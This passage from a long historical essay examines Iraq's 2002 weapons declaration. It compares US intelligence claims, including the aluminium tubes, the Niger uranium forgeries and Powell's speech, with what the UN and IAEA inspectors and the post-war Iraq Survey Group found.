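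By then Powell had told the Council that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, though he acknowledged that others disagreed. He asked why Iraq would keep refining the tubes' specifications if they were for rockets, which would blow up when used.

The IAEA found an explanation for the tubes' tolerances (the permitted variations in size) in Iraq's files. ElBaradei presented it on 7 March 2003 in a statement published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq: An Update*. Iraq had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Its copies did not work well. The project stalled for long periods, and several committees took it up in turn, each changing the specifications. Iraq supplied the designs, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and inspectors compared these with what the staff told them.

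The IAEA also brought in experts who had made centrifuges. They concluded that the tubes were "not likely to have been related" to centrifuges and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them. They also examined the magnets. Iraq had declared twelve designs, and none of the declared magnets could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing. The inspectors traced magnets Iraq had bought to missile guidance systems, industrial machines, electricity meters and field telephones. The IAEA was still contacting foreign manufacturers about magnets when the inspections ended.

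Iraq could have forged some of these papers, but the forgeries would have had to describe a rocket project going back to the 1980s and match a real production line and the accounts of its staff.

### The uranium papers

The Niger story began with three reports that a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002. One contained the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and in February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador who had once served in Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract. He recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 to discuss commercial relations, which he took to mean uranium, but he let the matter drop because of the sanctions. His account was evidence against a sale, but also weak evidence that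 Iraq had been interested.

The Americans first received the papers themselves on 9 October 2002, when an Italian journalist gave a set to the US embassy in Rome. That month, the State Department's intelligence bureau warned other agencies that it seriously doubted the papers were genuine. CIA officers who were given the papers did not keep copies, and the agency's weapons analysts did not ask for them until months later. In December, the State Department nevertheless put the Niger uranium on its list of omissions from Iraq's declaration.

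The CIA kept repeating the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. In mid-January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking US military officer, asked what evidence of a nuclear programme there was besides the aluminium tubes. The weapons analysts replied with a paper on uranium from Africa that did not mention the doubts about the claim. On 28 January President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Saddam had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. The White House had cut a similar claim from an earlier speech after the CIA objected that it was unconfirmed, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Powell left the uranium out when he spoke to the Security Council eight days later.

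The United States gave the papers to the IAEA in February and said it was concerned about their "veracity", as the CIA recorded in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003). The inspectors did not need secret sources to check them. They compared the papers with genuine letters from Niger's government and found forged signatures, misspelled words, a faulty letterhead, odd stamps and officials with the wrong titles. The supposed agreement cited an outdated law and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

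The forger had built the papers around a real trip. One of the letters concerned a visit to Niger by Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican, and Iraq told the IAEA that an official had visited several African countries, including Niger, in February 1999. Analysts who checked the reports against other intelligence found signs of the trip, which made the supposed uranium sale look more plausible than it was.

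On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were "not authentic" and that "these specific allegations are unfounded". He also reported no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. The CIA did not dispute his finding on the documents, and in early April it withdrew the three original reports after concluding that they came from the same forgeries.

The British government maintained that it had other intelligence that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Britain had published its claim on 24 September 2002, two weeks before the papers reached the embassy in Rome, and had claimed that Iraq sought uranium, not that it had bought any. In 2004 an official British review under Lord Butler accepted the claim as well founded. The IAEA noted in its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) that a forged contract did not prove that Iraq had never tried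 to buy uranium.

But nobody outside the intelligence services could test the British evidence as the IAEA had tested the letters. The CIA reviewed the remaining reporting and wrote in June 2003 that it no longer believed there was enough to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. Even if Iraq had asked about uranium in 1999, that would not show that it had undeclared uranium in 2002. Its known stock was stored at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors counted and weighed it in December 2002 and found nothing missing.

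### Powell's speech, satellite pictures and drones

On 5 February 2003 Powell spent more than an hour presenting the American case to the Security Council. According to the text published by ReliefWeb as *Iraq* (2003), he played recordings of Iraqi officers discussing what to remove before inspectors came, showed satellite photographs, and said that, by a conservative estimate, Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent. He also covered the tubes, missiles, drones, the mobile laboratories described by Curveball, and alleged links to terrorists. Several Council members then asked for more time for inspections, and France proposed strengthening them, according to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence* (2003).

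Powell presented the photographs as evidence that Iraq was hiding chemical weapons, although overhead images could not show what was in the shells. One pair showed a depot with what he said were signs of chemical munitions, including a decontamination truck, and then the same place after the signs had gone. On 14 February, Blix said that the two pictures did not prove that Iraq was clearing the site of forbidden munitions, and that the movement could just as easily have had another explanation, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Blix queries US 'evidence' on Iraq* (2003).

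In September 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency told military planners in a study that it had no reliable information on whether Iraq was making or stockpiling chemical weapons, although Iraq had renovated two plants from its old programme. The following month, American intelligence agencies wrote in the National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had resumed production and probably held up to 500 tons.

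Satellite pictures were more useful for deciding where inspectors should go. The IAEA visited every building that imagery showed Iraq had altered or built since 1998, and found no prohibited nuclear work there. Blix said in December 2002 that his inspectors had been to several publicly debated sites, and that questions about the sites' use "may have been answered".

Most US agencies judged that Iraq was developing small drones that were probably intended to spread biological agents. The US Air Force's intelligence director disagreed in a note to the estimate's key judgments, which the White House released after the war. He thought the aircraft's small size strongly suggested reconnaissance, though he accepted that any such drone could carry an agent. Powell told the Council that Iraq could use drones against its neighbours or, if it transported them, against the United States.

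The inspectors failed to settle only one technical claim, that Iraq had a drone programme for spraying chemical or biological agents. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, which draws on UNMOVIC's report of May 2003, they found fuel tanks that Iraq had modified so that they might spray such agents, but could not determine whether Iraq had such a programme.

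### The inspections

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, and 88 of the sites were new to inspectors. The IAEA carried out 237 inspections at 148 locations, 27 of them new, and entered more than 1,600 buildings. It also drove about 8,000 kilometres with radiation detectors and sampled Iraq's rivers and canals.

The IAEA reported that Iraq gave it access to every facility it asked for, including presidential compounds and private homes, "without conditions or delay". UNMOVIC found access prompt in nearly all cases and saw no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew in advance where its teams were going. The problems in the first weeks were small. At one site, for example, the staff were away because it was Friday, the Muslim day of rest, and they had locked some doors. The Iraqis offered to break them open, then agreed to seal them overnight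 instead.

Iraq cooperated much less over witnesses. UNMOVIC asked for 54 private interviews with scientists and got 14. The people the IAEA wanted to interview refused at first to speak without an Iraqi official present, then agreed on the condition that they could tape the conversation and keep the tape. Only two spoke alone and untaped. A scientist who expects his government to listen to the tape will repeat the official account whether or not it is true. UNMOVIC had finally received the names of people who helped destroy the anthrax, but its inspectors had to leave before interviewing them.

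On 16 January, at the Ukhaider ammunition depot, inspectors found 11 empty chemical warheads for 122-millimetre rockets and a twelfth that needed further examination. The warheads were in excellent condition and resembled ones that Iraq had imported in the late 1980s, according to UN News' *UN inspectors report finding empty chemical warheads in Iraq* (2003). The bunkers that held them were built in the late 1990s, so somebody had moved the warheads there long after Iraq should have given them up. Inspectors eventually found 14 such warheads in all, and Iraq declared another four. Tests on all 18 found no trace of prohibited chemicals, according to UNMOVIC (2004).

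The find confirmed that Iraq's account was incomplete, but 18 empty warheads were very few compared with the nearly 30,000 empty munitions on the State Department's list. They could have been part of a hidden stock or leftovers that nobody had noticed.

Inspectors searching an Iraqi scientist's home also found many documents on enriching uranium by laser. The papers dated from before 1991 and did not change the IAEA's view of the programme. ElBaradei cited them as an example of what Iraq should have been handing over without being asked.

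An excavation that Iraq began in early 2003 supported its account of the 157 R-400 bombs that had held biological agents. The dig, at the site where Iraq said it had destroyed them, accounted for 104 bombs. UNSCOM had dug up 24 there earlier, bringing the total to 128. Liquid from two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax.

### The Al Samoud missile

Iraq itself had reported the most important violation, the Al Samoud's test flights beyond the 150-kilometre limit. In February 2003 UNMOVIC convened missile experts from several countries, who used Iraq's data and concluded unanimously that the Al Samoud 2 exceeded the limit. Iraqi officials tried to persuade the inspectors that the missile was within the permitted range, as Blix told the Council on 7 March in a speech reproduced by Al-Bab. UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and Iraq began doing so on 1 March.

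By 17 March Iraq had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads, according to an inspectors' statement published by the IAEA (2003). About 25 missiles and six of the nine launchers were left. Iraq had been less open about the engines, admitting that it had imported 131 outside the UN's import rules, while UNMOVIC put the total at about 380.

Both sides could cite the episode as evidence. Iraq had built a prohibited weapon and understated how many engines it bought, but it destroyed most of its stock while an invasion force was gathering on its borders. A government that meant to hide its whole arsenal would be unlikely to have volunteered the test results, though it might have given up a missile to protect something worse.

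### What Blix and ElBaradei concluded

Blix's judgments changed as Iraq's behaviour did. In his statement to the Council, *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, he said that Iraq still did not seem to have come to a "genuine acceptance" of disarmament. On 14 February, after more than 400 inspections, he reported that inspectors had found only a few empty chemical munitions. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he said that the items unaccounted for might not exist, but that Iraq had to answer the questions about them and not belittle them. By 7 March he thought that Iraq had become more active. He told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

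On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said that Iraqi industry had decayed at most sites, partly because it had lost skilled people and foreign support. The IAEA later wrote that it could have given the Security Council credible assurance within two or three more months if Iraq had kept cooperating. It had found no sign of work on weapon design since 1991, but it needed more time to reach a definite conclusion.

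Blix reported to the Council for the last time on 5 June 2003. UNMOVIC had found no evidence of continued or resumed programmes, or of significant quantities of banned items, apart from the Al Samoud 2. The long list of open questions had not become shorter, and some of the items on it might still exist. But Blix said "it is not justified to jump to the conclusion" that they did merely because they were unaccounted for (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003).

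### What a search that finds nothing can show

Inspectors found no sign of uranium enrichment. This was strong evidence that Iraq had no large enrichment programme, because they would probably have detected one, but weaker evidence that it had no small one. An enrichment plant needs buildings, machines, uranium and trained staff, and it can leave radioactive traces in its surroundings. The IAEA's water survey was sensitive enough to detect the isotopes that Iraqi hospitals were allowed to use, and inspectors had accounted for all the critical machine tools they had tagged before 1998.

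Old chemical and biological weapons were much easier to hide. The 10,000 litres of anthrax that UNMOVIC thought might still exist would have fitted in a single road tanker, and inspectors could easily have missed it in several hundred visits. They could show that Iraq was not making anthrax at the plants they visited, but not that it had none buried in the desert. They also could not always verify Iraq's account of past events. Iraq said it had used part of its stock of HMX, a powerful explosive, in civilian work, and the IAEA found traces of it at the declared sites but could not measure how much had been used in past explosions.

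American and British officials replied that inspectors would also find nothing if Iraq had hidden its weapons well. "Inspectors are inspectors; they are not detectives," Powell told the Council on 5 February. Later that month Tony Blair, the British prime minister, told Parliament that inspectors could not be expected to find weapons without Iraq's help in a country about the size of France. The CIA attributed its own lack of information partly to Iraq's success at concealment.

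This argument had some historical support. In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they found that its programme was far more advanced than they had thought. UNSCOM was also reassured in June 1995 and proved wrong within months. In December 2002 Blix warned that none of his methods could guarantee finding everything Iraq might have concealed.

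But the argument was much weaker for an enrichment plant than for a tanker of anthrax. It also left Iraq no way to pass an inspection. The CIA had reasoned similarly when it took UNSCOM's failure to find mobile plants as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. A week before the war, the Congressional Research Service (2003) wrote that judging Iraq's compliance might depend less on evidence than on assumptions about how well inspections worked.

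Skilled concealment also could not explain why the specific allegations had failed. Iraq had not forged the Niger letters or given the Army's rocket analysts the wrong measurements. The allegations were part of the reason for thinking that Iraq had a hidden programme, so their failure weakened the case for skilled concealment.

ElBaradei repeatedly asked governments for information that his teams could act on. More arrived towards the end, but the IAEA still described the information as limited. Governments may have held some back to protect their sources. If governments knew that Iraq had weapons but not where they were, the inspectors needed time to search, and the IAEA was asking for only two or three more months. On 17 March the UN ordered its staff out because an attack was imminent.

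## What the post-war search found, item by item

An invasion force entered Iraq within days of the inspectors' departure. Its search teams did not need Iraq's consent and, unlike UNMOVIC and the IAEA, could read captured government papers and question Iraqi officials in custody. This let them check the declaration for the first time against information the Iraqi government had not disclosed.

### The Iraq Survey Group

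The search began badly. In September 2002 the Pentagon had asked former UNSCOM inspectors how to look for Iraq's weapons, and they recommended an investigation with the help of Iraqis. War planners instead created a military unit, the 75th Expeditionary Task Force, which followed the invasion from one suspected site to the next and found no weapons. Charles Duelfer recalls in *Finding the Truth*, an article for the CIA's journal, that military and CIA teams were meanwhile looking for Iraqi scientists without coordinating.

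In May 2003 the Defense Department and the CIA set up the Iraq Survey Group to take over the search. About 1,600 people worked for it, including support staff and contractors, and some were British or Australian. Major General Keith Dayton organised it from one of Saddam's palaces near Baghdad airport. David Kay, a civilian adviser to the CIA director, first set the strategy. He had led the IAEA inspection that caught Iraq hiding uranium-enrichment equipment in June 1991. Kay concluded that there were no stockpiles, left Iraq in December 2003 and resigned the next month. Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, replaced him and published the main report on 30 September 2004. Both men had dealt with Iraqi deception before, so neither had much reason to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt.

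The search teams started with a list of more than 500 sites drawn up before the war, but looters had got to many of them first. Iraqis offered tips about hidden weapons, but these almost never proved true and were often attempts to get a reward. Troops had seized thousands of boxes of papers, and hundreds of linguists worked through them, mostly in Qatar. Some of the papers that looked most interesting turned out to be forgeries.

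The group learned most by interviewing hundreds of Iraqis, including Saddam, whom an FBI agent talked to for several hours a day over several months. But many of the scientists stopped helping after American officials said publicly that weapons technicians might stand trial, and more stopped when they began to fear the insurgents. Saddam's government did not always record his decisions on sensitive matters, so documents could not answer some questions. Few of the group's analysts had worked in Iraq before, and many left just as they were learning their subject. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004) quotes the group's admission that its ability to gather information was "in most ways more limited" than the UN inspectors'.

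The Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) put Iraq's munitions at 600,000 tons or more, of which the group's experts had reviewed at most about a tenth. They had fully evaluated less than a quarter of 1 per cent of more than 10,000 weapons caches. They concentrated on the most likely places, such as the depots of trusted Republican Guard divisions around Baghdad. This search would probably have found a large stock of chemical shells ready for use, because an army that means to fire them must keep them near its guns. It could easily have missed a single buried cache, and the group did not rule out "a few large caches".

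### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and found "no credible indications" that it had made any since. The group spoke to nearly 30 of about 60 leading experts from the old programme. None admitted to doing weapons work after 1991 or to knowing of anyone who had. People who fear a trial will say this whether or not it is true, so the physical evidence matters more. The group found no chemical plant set up to make agents or their main ingredients, no industrial production of the phosphorus compounds needed for nerve agents, and no credible sign that Iraq had tried to import those compounds in quantity.

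Iraq could still have made large amounts of mustard gas within three to six months. One former expert thought that nerve agent would have taken up to two years and required imported ingredients. Iraq had therefore kept some ability to make chemical weapons but had not used it.

The group relied heavily on Mahmud Bilal, the scientist who had directed the destruction, for its account of that work, and called this reliance "a weakness in our analysis". Bilal insisted that Iraq's declaration was completely accurate about the destruction of chemical munitions. He was vouching for his own work, but UNSCOM had verified parts of his account.

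In August 1995, shortly after Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan, Hussam Amin wrote privately to Saddam's son Qusay to warn him what Kamel might tell the UN. Amin, who later prepared the 2002 declaration, listed several undeclared matters, including the biological weapons and a second plant that had made the agents. He also wrote that Iraq had destroyed the biological weapons in the summer of 1991, not in the autumn of 1990 as it had told the UN. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare*, he did not say that Iraq still had any chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The group judged the letter authentic, and Amin acknowledged writing it. He had no obvious reason to leave hidden weapons off a list of secrets meant for Saddam's family.

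The Iraq Survey Group was less certain about biological weapons. It judged that Iraq "appears to have destroyed" the undeclared weapons in 1991 and 1992 and "probably" destroyed the remaining bulk agent, but it had no documents to prove this. It found no biological weapons and no sign of a military programme after 1996. Iraq had greatly expanded the Al Hakam plant between 1992 and 1994, under cover of civilian work, to keep the option of making such weapons. The group judged that Iraq gave up the programme in late 1995 because discovery would have hurt its chances of ending sanctions. The group recovered some seed stocks, the bacteria used to grow larger batches, which an Iraqi official had kept until 2003.

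The group found "no evidence to suggest concerted efforts to restart" the nuclear programme after 1991, according to Arms Control Today. Duelfer testified that Saddam still had nuclear ambitions, but that sanctions had left Iraq's ability to build a bomb and keep the necessary staff in "decay". He also told senators that the aluminium tubes were solely for conventional rockets. At the Taji depot, which Powell had mentioned in his speech, the group found 81-millimetre rockets and tubes of the kind he had described.

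On 6 October 2004 Duelfer gave the Senate Armed Services Committee his overall judgment that "retained stocks do not exist" (quoted by RFE/RL). He could not definitively rule them out, or exclude the possibility that Iraq had moved material abroad before the war, but the group had found no evidence of such a transfer. The group published its last additions in April 2005, and *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* (Kerr, 2005) reports that they supported the earlier findings.

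### The eight charges of December 2002

The table compares each charge on the State Department's list of omissions with Iraq's account and with what the Iraq Survey Group and the UN inspectors found.

| Heading and charge | What Iraq declared | What the searches found | Verdict on the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological agents: Iraq could have grown three times as much anthrax as it admitted | It made 8,445 litres and destroyed what was left at Al Hakam in July and August 1991 | Iraq probably made thousands of litres more and lied about where it dumped some of it. Nobody found any left | Wrong about production and disposal. Probably right that none remained |
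| Missiles: Iraq made fuels for a missile it did not admit having, and a wider missile broke the 150 km limit | Its missiles stayed within the limit | The Al Samoud 2 broke the limit. Iraq also had plans or designs for missiles of 400 to 1,000 km, none of which reached production | Wrong about range, incomplete about designs |
| Uranium: Iraq hid efforts to buy it from Niger | Nothing about Niger | No evidence that Iraq sought uranium abroad after 1991. It refused a private offer of help in getting some from Congo | Right |
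| VX: Iraq did not answer the experts' doubts | It filled three bombs with VX, but only for storage tests | The Iraq Survey Group reported, without giving a source, that Iraq had dropped the three bombs on Iran in 1988. Nobody explained the traces on missile warheads | Not settled, and possibly wrong about the bombs |
| Filled munitions: Iraq could not prove the loss or destruction of 550 mustard shells and 400 bombs | It lost the shells after the Gulf War and destroyed the bombs | Witnesses disagreed about the shells. The group could account for about 132 of the 157 biological bombs | Not settled |
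| Empty munitions: nearly 30,000 were missing | It destroyed its empty bombs and rockets | Inspectors and Iraq produced 18 empty warheads in 2003. Nobody found a large stock | Not settled |
| Drones: Iraq denied that they could be for spraying chemical or biological agents | No connection with such agents | Iraq had designed its recent drones for surveillance, electronic warfare and air defence | Right about their purpose, disputed about their range |
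| Mobile biological facilities: Iraq did not mention them | Only refrigeration vehicles and food-testing laboratories | No such facilities. The two captured trailers made hydrogen | Right |

The State Department was right to fault the declaration on anthrax, missiles and VX. Those charges came from UNSCOM's records or Iraq's own disclosures. The department was wrong about Niger and the mobile facilities, where the charges came from American intelligence and the fact sheet gave no basis for them. Leaving out every item that did not come from an inspector or from Iraq would have made the list much more accurate.

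Even where a charge against the declaration was correct, Iraq did not necessarily still have the weapon. Its account of anthrax was false because it had made more in 1990 and 1991 than it admitted, but as far as anyone has been able to establish, it destroyed the undeclared anthrax too. The missile charge was the exception, because the Al Samoud 2 existed and Iraq had delivered it to its army.

### The anthrax near the palace

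UNMOVIC had suspected that Iraq made more anthrax than it declared, and the post-war interviews supported this. The Iraq Survey Group's annex *Bulk BW Agents* cites a former member of the programme who said Iraq had used about 550 kilograms of the growth medium it had declared "lost" to make undeclared anthrax. Another Iraqi said that Al Hakam kept working until the day before the Gulf War began in January 1991, and that the foot-and-mouth vaccine plant also made anthrax. Iraq had denied both. The group asked other leading figures to confirm these accounts but learned nothing further, so it wrote only that Iraq "probably" did not declare thousands of litres.

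Inspectors were also right to doubt that Iraq had destroyed all its anthrax at Al Hakam. In April 1991 staff moved some of the anthrax and botulinum toxin to a bungalow at Radwaniyah, on the edge of Baghdad. They were supposed to take it back to Al Hakam for disposal, but they destroyed it at Radwaniyah and dumped it on the ground within sight of a presidential palace. Those responsible said they were afraid to tell the government. They did not tell the UN either, and revealed it only several months after the 2003 invasion. Another scientist said that Iraq had destroyed three tons of anthrax at the Aziziyah firing range.

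These accounts largely explain the 10,000 litres of anthrax that UNMOVIC had thought might still exist. Iraq seems to have destroyed some of its anthrax elsewhere instead of returning it to Al Hakam. The Iraq Survey Group thought there was "only a very small chance" that Iraq had kept any undeclared anthrax until 2003, though it could prove neither that Iraq had kept some nor that it had destroyed everything. The witnesses agreed on little beyond the year. The group could not trace 22 of the 47 mobile tanks and fermenters that Iraq had in 1990. In its comments on the report, UNMOVIC (2004) still treated the total as unresolved and pointed out that soil samples from Radwaniyah could test the story.

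Iraq had declared that it destroyed 157 R-400 bombs filled with biological agents, but searchers found no trace of about 25 of them. Bilal told the group that the figure of 157 came from an officer's diary and was a mistake. By his count, Iraq had made 200 casings for biological use, destroyed 133 or 134 of them at Aziziyah and 60 or 61 empty ones under UNSCOM's supervision, and thrown six defective ones into a river. Those figures add up to 200. If he was right, the missing 25 bombs had never been filled, and the inspectors had spent years searching for them because of an error in Iraq's own records. His figure for the supervised destruction does not quite match UNSCOM's, which was 58, so his count is plausible but not proven.

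### VX, rebels and secret laboratories

Iraq had always described the three VX bombs as part of a storage test, but the Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq dropped them on an unidentified place in Iran in 1988. UNMOVIC complained that the group gave no source or corroboration for this, and Hussein Kamel had told the inspectors in 1995 that Iraq did not use its VX bombs. The declaration may have been false on this point, but the group's report alone does not establish that. The group did not explain the traces on the missile warheads or add anything about how much VX Iraq had made in 1990 and how.

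Iraq concealed some things that no one had listed as unresolved, so UNSCOM's unanswered questions were a poor guide to where it had lied. Several sources told the group that Iraq had dropped R-400 bombs on Shia rebels in March 1991, weeks after the Gulf War. UN inspectors, unaware of the attack, had recorded those bombs as accounted for. Bilal also mentioned ten tons of a mustard gas ingredient that Iraq had never declared, because everyone had forgotten it until a month after the rest of the destruction.

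Iraq's intelligence service ran secret, undeclared laboratories from 1991 to 2003. Its scientists studied poisons for assassination and, according to the group, tested them on human beings, some of whom died. The human testing seems to have continued until the mid-1990s. Sources said the service had also planned to make mustard gas and sarin. The group found no evidence that the service had done so or that the laboratories were connected to military weapons, but it found many of the sites cleaned out or looted, and the officials it interviewed revealed very little.

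The group considered the laboratories an obvious omission and wrote that neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC had known the biological laboratories existed. UNMOVIC was less sure that the laboratories' equipment and activities would have brought them under UN monitoring. It also said that it had known of the intelligence service's role and that UN inspectors had visited some of the facilities. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different buildings.

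### Missiles on paper, and missing papers

Iraq did more forbidden work on missiles than on anything else. After the inspectors left in 1998, its engineers drew up plans or designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres and for a 1,000-kilometre cruise missile. The Iraq Survey Group wrote in its volume on delivery systems that only one of these reportedly got past the design phase. Iraq also built a test stand that, with some changes, could have held larger engines than the Al Samoud 2 missile needed. Russian engineers had helped with the Al Samoud 2, and Iraq hid its foreign experts from the UN teams when inspections resumed.

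UNMOVIC was not very impressed by the designs. Many of the interviews contradicted each other, and the drawings of the engine clusters looked "rudimentary". UNMOVIC read the group's report as counting more than 680 engines imported after 1998, while Iraq had declared 380. The group's own summary says at least 380 were imported. Iraq does not seem to have had the Scuds it was long feared to have. Two of the 819 it had imported were still unaccounted for, but officials and some documents indicated that it had kept none after 1991.

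Duelfer told senators that Iraq had tested some drones beyond the range the UN allowed, but UN inspectors reported in September 2004 that they had found no evidence of this. *The search for WMD*, a chapter of the Iraq Inquiry's report, cites the former director of the Iraqi centre responsible, who confirmed that a drone had flown 500 kilometres in June 2002 and said it was not for chemical or biological agents. If he was right about the flight, Iraq had concealed a violation, but not the one the State Department alleged.

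The most damaging report concerned the preparation of the declaration. In late 2002, a few weeks before UNMOVIC arrived, staff of Amin's directorate reportedly received orders to collect every document showing a mismatch between the number of chemical and biological munitions Iraq had produced and the number it had used or destroyed. The papers filled 16 boxes, which went to the intelligence service to be hidden or disposed of. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq continued to conceal documents from 1998 until 2003.

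Iraqi officials told Blix in those months that they had nothing more to give him. If the report is right, they had 16 boxes of papers on exactly the questions he was asking. The papers would not necessarily have shown hidden weapons, because a mismatch can come from bad records, as may have happened with the 25 bombs. But the officials who collected the papers had a file on the gaps in their own account, which Iraq submitted as complete.

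### Old shells in the desert

UNMOVIC counted 53 old chemical munitions that the Iraq Survey Group found between March 2003 and September 2004. The group found most of them after May 2004, when it began recovering artillery shells and rockets by the dozen. They contained remnants of chemical agents and their decay products, and all dated from before 1991. The most serious find was a 152-millimetre shell containing ingredients for the nerve agent sarin. Insurgents had tried to use the shell as a roadside bomb. The group thought that such munitions had either escaped destruction in 1991 or survived it with partial damage, and that more might turn up "in the months and years ahead".

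Amin had told reporters that Iraq was "empty" of such weapons. These finds show that this was not literally true, but they are poor evidence that he lied. The group could not establish whether Iraq had already declared these munitions or tried to destroy them, and it judged that some came from stocks the army had abandoned. Iraq had used more than 100,000 chemical munitions in the 1980s, so 53 would be about one for every 2,000 used. Iraq could not have declared shells it did not know it had. The few dozen corroded munitions also fell far short of the American estimate of up to 500 tons of chemical agent.

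The 550 mustard shells could be a more serious contradiction. Most officials told the Iraq Survey Group that the shells had burned by accident near Karbala. But Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the former head of military industry, said that the Special Republican Guard still had all of them in early 2003, at a base in Suwayrah, south-east of Baghdad. He said that a high-level committee had decided to declare them, and that Iraq did so just before the war. Another senior official, Amir Rashid, agreed that the committee had discussed the shells in February or March 2003, but he remembered the discussion being about the fire. Amin did not remember Suwayrah coming up.

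Huwaysh's claim that Iraq had just declared the 550 missing shells is hard to reconcile with an Iraqi commission's suggestion in March 2003 that they might never have existed. Still, he was in a position to know, and the group remained concerned about where the shells were. If he was telling the truth, Iraq had kept a small but usable stock of chemical weapons while denying that it had any.

### Was the declaration "broadly accurate"?

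The week after Duelfer testified, Scott Ritter, a UN weapons inspector in Iraq from 1991 to 1998, called the declaration "the most accurate compilation of data yet assembled" on Iraq's weapons programmes in an opinion article in the Taipei Times. He thought it better than Duelfer's report, which he said contained too much speculation. Iraq had disarmed, he wrote, and nobody had contradicted Saddam on "a single point of substantive fact".

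Ritter was right about the central question, and his view of the document has some support too. UNMOVIC noted that the group's history of the weapons programmes drew heavily on Iraq's declarations, and that the interviews had generally reinforced what Iraq had told the UN before the war. But his last claim was wrong, because Iraq had given false accounts of when it stopped producing anthrax and how it disposed of it. It may also have lied about the VX bombs. Much of the evidence for this was testimony without physical proof, which is the best defence of Ritter. However, UNSCOM had found anthrax in the vaccine plant's equipment, and Iraq's own test data had shown the missile's excessive range.

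Duelfer did not dispute that the weapons were gone, but he called Saddam's decision to give them up "a tactical retreat in his ongoing struggle", as the Acronym Institute quotes him. He said Saddam intended to start again once sanctions ended, and Saddam's former secretary said Saddam had implied this. According to Huwaysh, Saddam asked in 1999 how long it would take to start producing chemical weapons. President Bush cited Duelfer's report as proof that Saddam had kept "the intent to produce weapons of mass destruction", and Jack Straw made a similar argument.

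The evidence that Saddam intended to resume weapons work was thinner than the evidence that the weapons had been destroyed. Huwaysh told Saddam that experts thought producing mustard gas would take about six months, and Saddam never followed up. Duelfer told the Senate committee that the Iraq Survey Group had found no explicit guidance from Saddam on resuming chemical weapons work. UNMOVIC objected that the group had often not supported its judgments about intentions and had not considered that UN monitoring was supposed to continue after sanctions ended. Kay told Arms Control Today that such monitoring would have detected a large restart, though it would not have stopped "small-scale cheating" with chemical or biological weapons and might have missed imported missiles.

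Duelfer answered that analysts should not expect to find a written plan, because Saddam's officials survived by guessing what he wanted. This may well have been true, and the people making the argument had interviewed Saddam and his ministers. But it makes the claim about Saddam's intentions about as hard to disprove as the CIA's belief that the mobile factories were too well hidden to find. It also has little bearing on the declaration, because Resolution 1441 required Iraq to declare its weapons and programmes, not a plan that existed only in Saddam's mind.

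Others held that the declaration breached the resolution regardless of what Iraq still had, and the Iraq Survey Group's biological findings support them. The group judged that Iraq had failed to comply up to the invasion, because it gave false production totals for anthrax and probably other agents and concealed what it had done with them. These were false statements in a declaration that had to be accurate and complete. On the strict reading of paragraph 4, a further material breach also required a failure to cooperate, and hiding foreign experts and boxes of papers would have met that condition. But the group also found that Baghdad had told its military leaders to "cooperate completely" with the inspectors, whom it saw as its best hope of ending sanctions.

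I would not want to choose between Ritter's main point and this one, and there is no need to.

 

Iraq had got rid of its chemical and biological stocks but had lied about how it did so. The declaration's central denial can fairly be called "broadly accurate", apart from the Al Samoud 2 missile, but that description is too generous for the accounts of 1991 that were supposed to prove the denial.

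Paragraph 4 of the resolution covered false statements whether or not the signatories knew they were false. The group suspected that Ahmad Murtada, who had supervised the biological programme for Hussein Kamel, knew about the undeclared dumping of the anthrax, but he denied it. The group never established whether Amir al-Saadi, Hussam Amin or Iraq's vice-president knew.

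## What Iraqi officials and records show about why a true denial looked false

Iraq's main denial was true, but its government had acted for years as though it were false. After the invasion, American interrogators could ask the people responsible why, and scholars could read papers that Saddam's officials never meant for outsiders.

### Tapes, prisoners and private papers

Saddam habitually recorded his meetings with advisers. Coalition forces captured many of the recordings and shipped them to the United States with other government records. The tapes are the best evidence of what the leadership believed because the speakers weren't trying to influence foreigners, though they may have been telling Saddam what he wanted to hear. One Republican Guard general told the Iraq Survey Group that any commander who spoke the truth to Saddam's son Qusay would "lose his head". *Sanctions with Inspectors*,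 a book chapter that draws on the captured records, includes conversations about inspections from 1991 to 1998. These show how Iraq's leaders thought about disclosure, but they don't cover the drafting of the declaration.

Most of the evidence for 2002 comes from prisoners and private papers. The prisoners had reason to fear a trial and to blame Saddam, or Hussein Kamel, who was dead. Huwaysh, the head of military industry, said he had told his staff to do nothing that might jeopardise the lifting of sanctions, but his subordinates said he had ignored the UN's restrictions.

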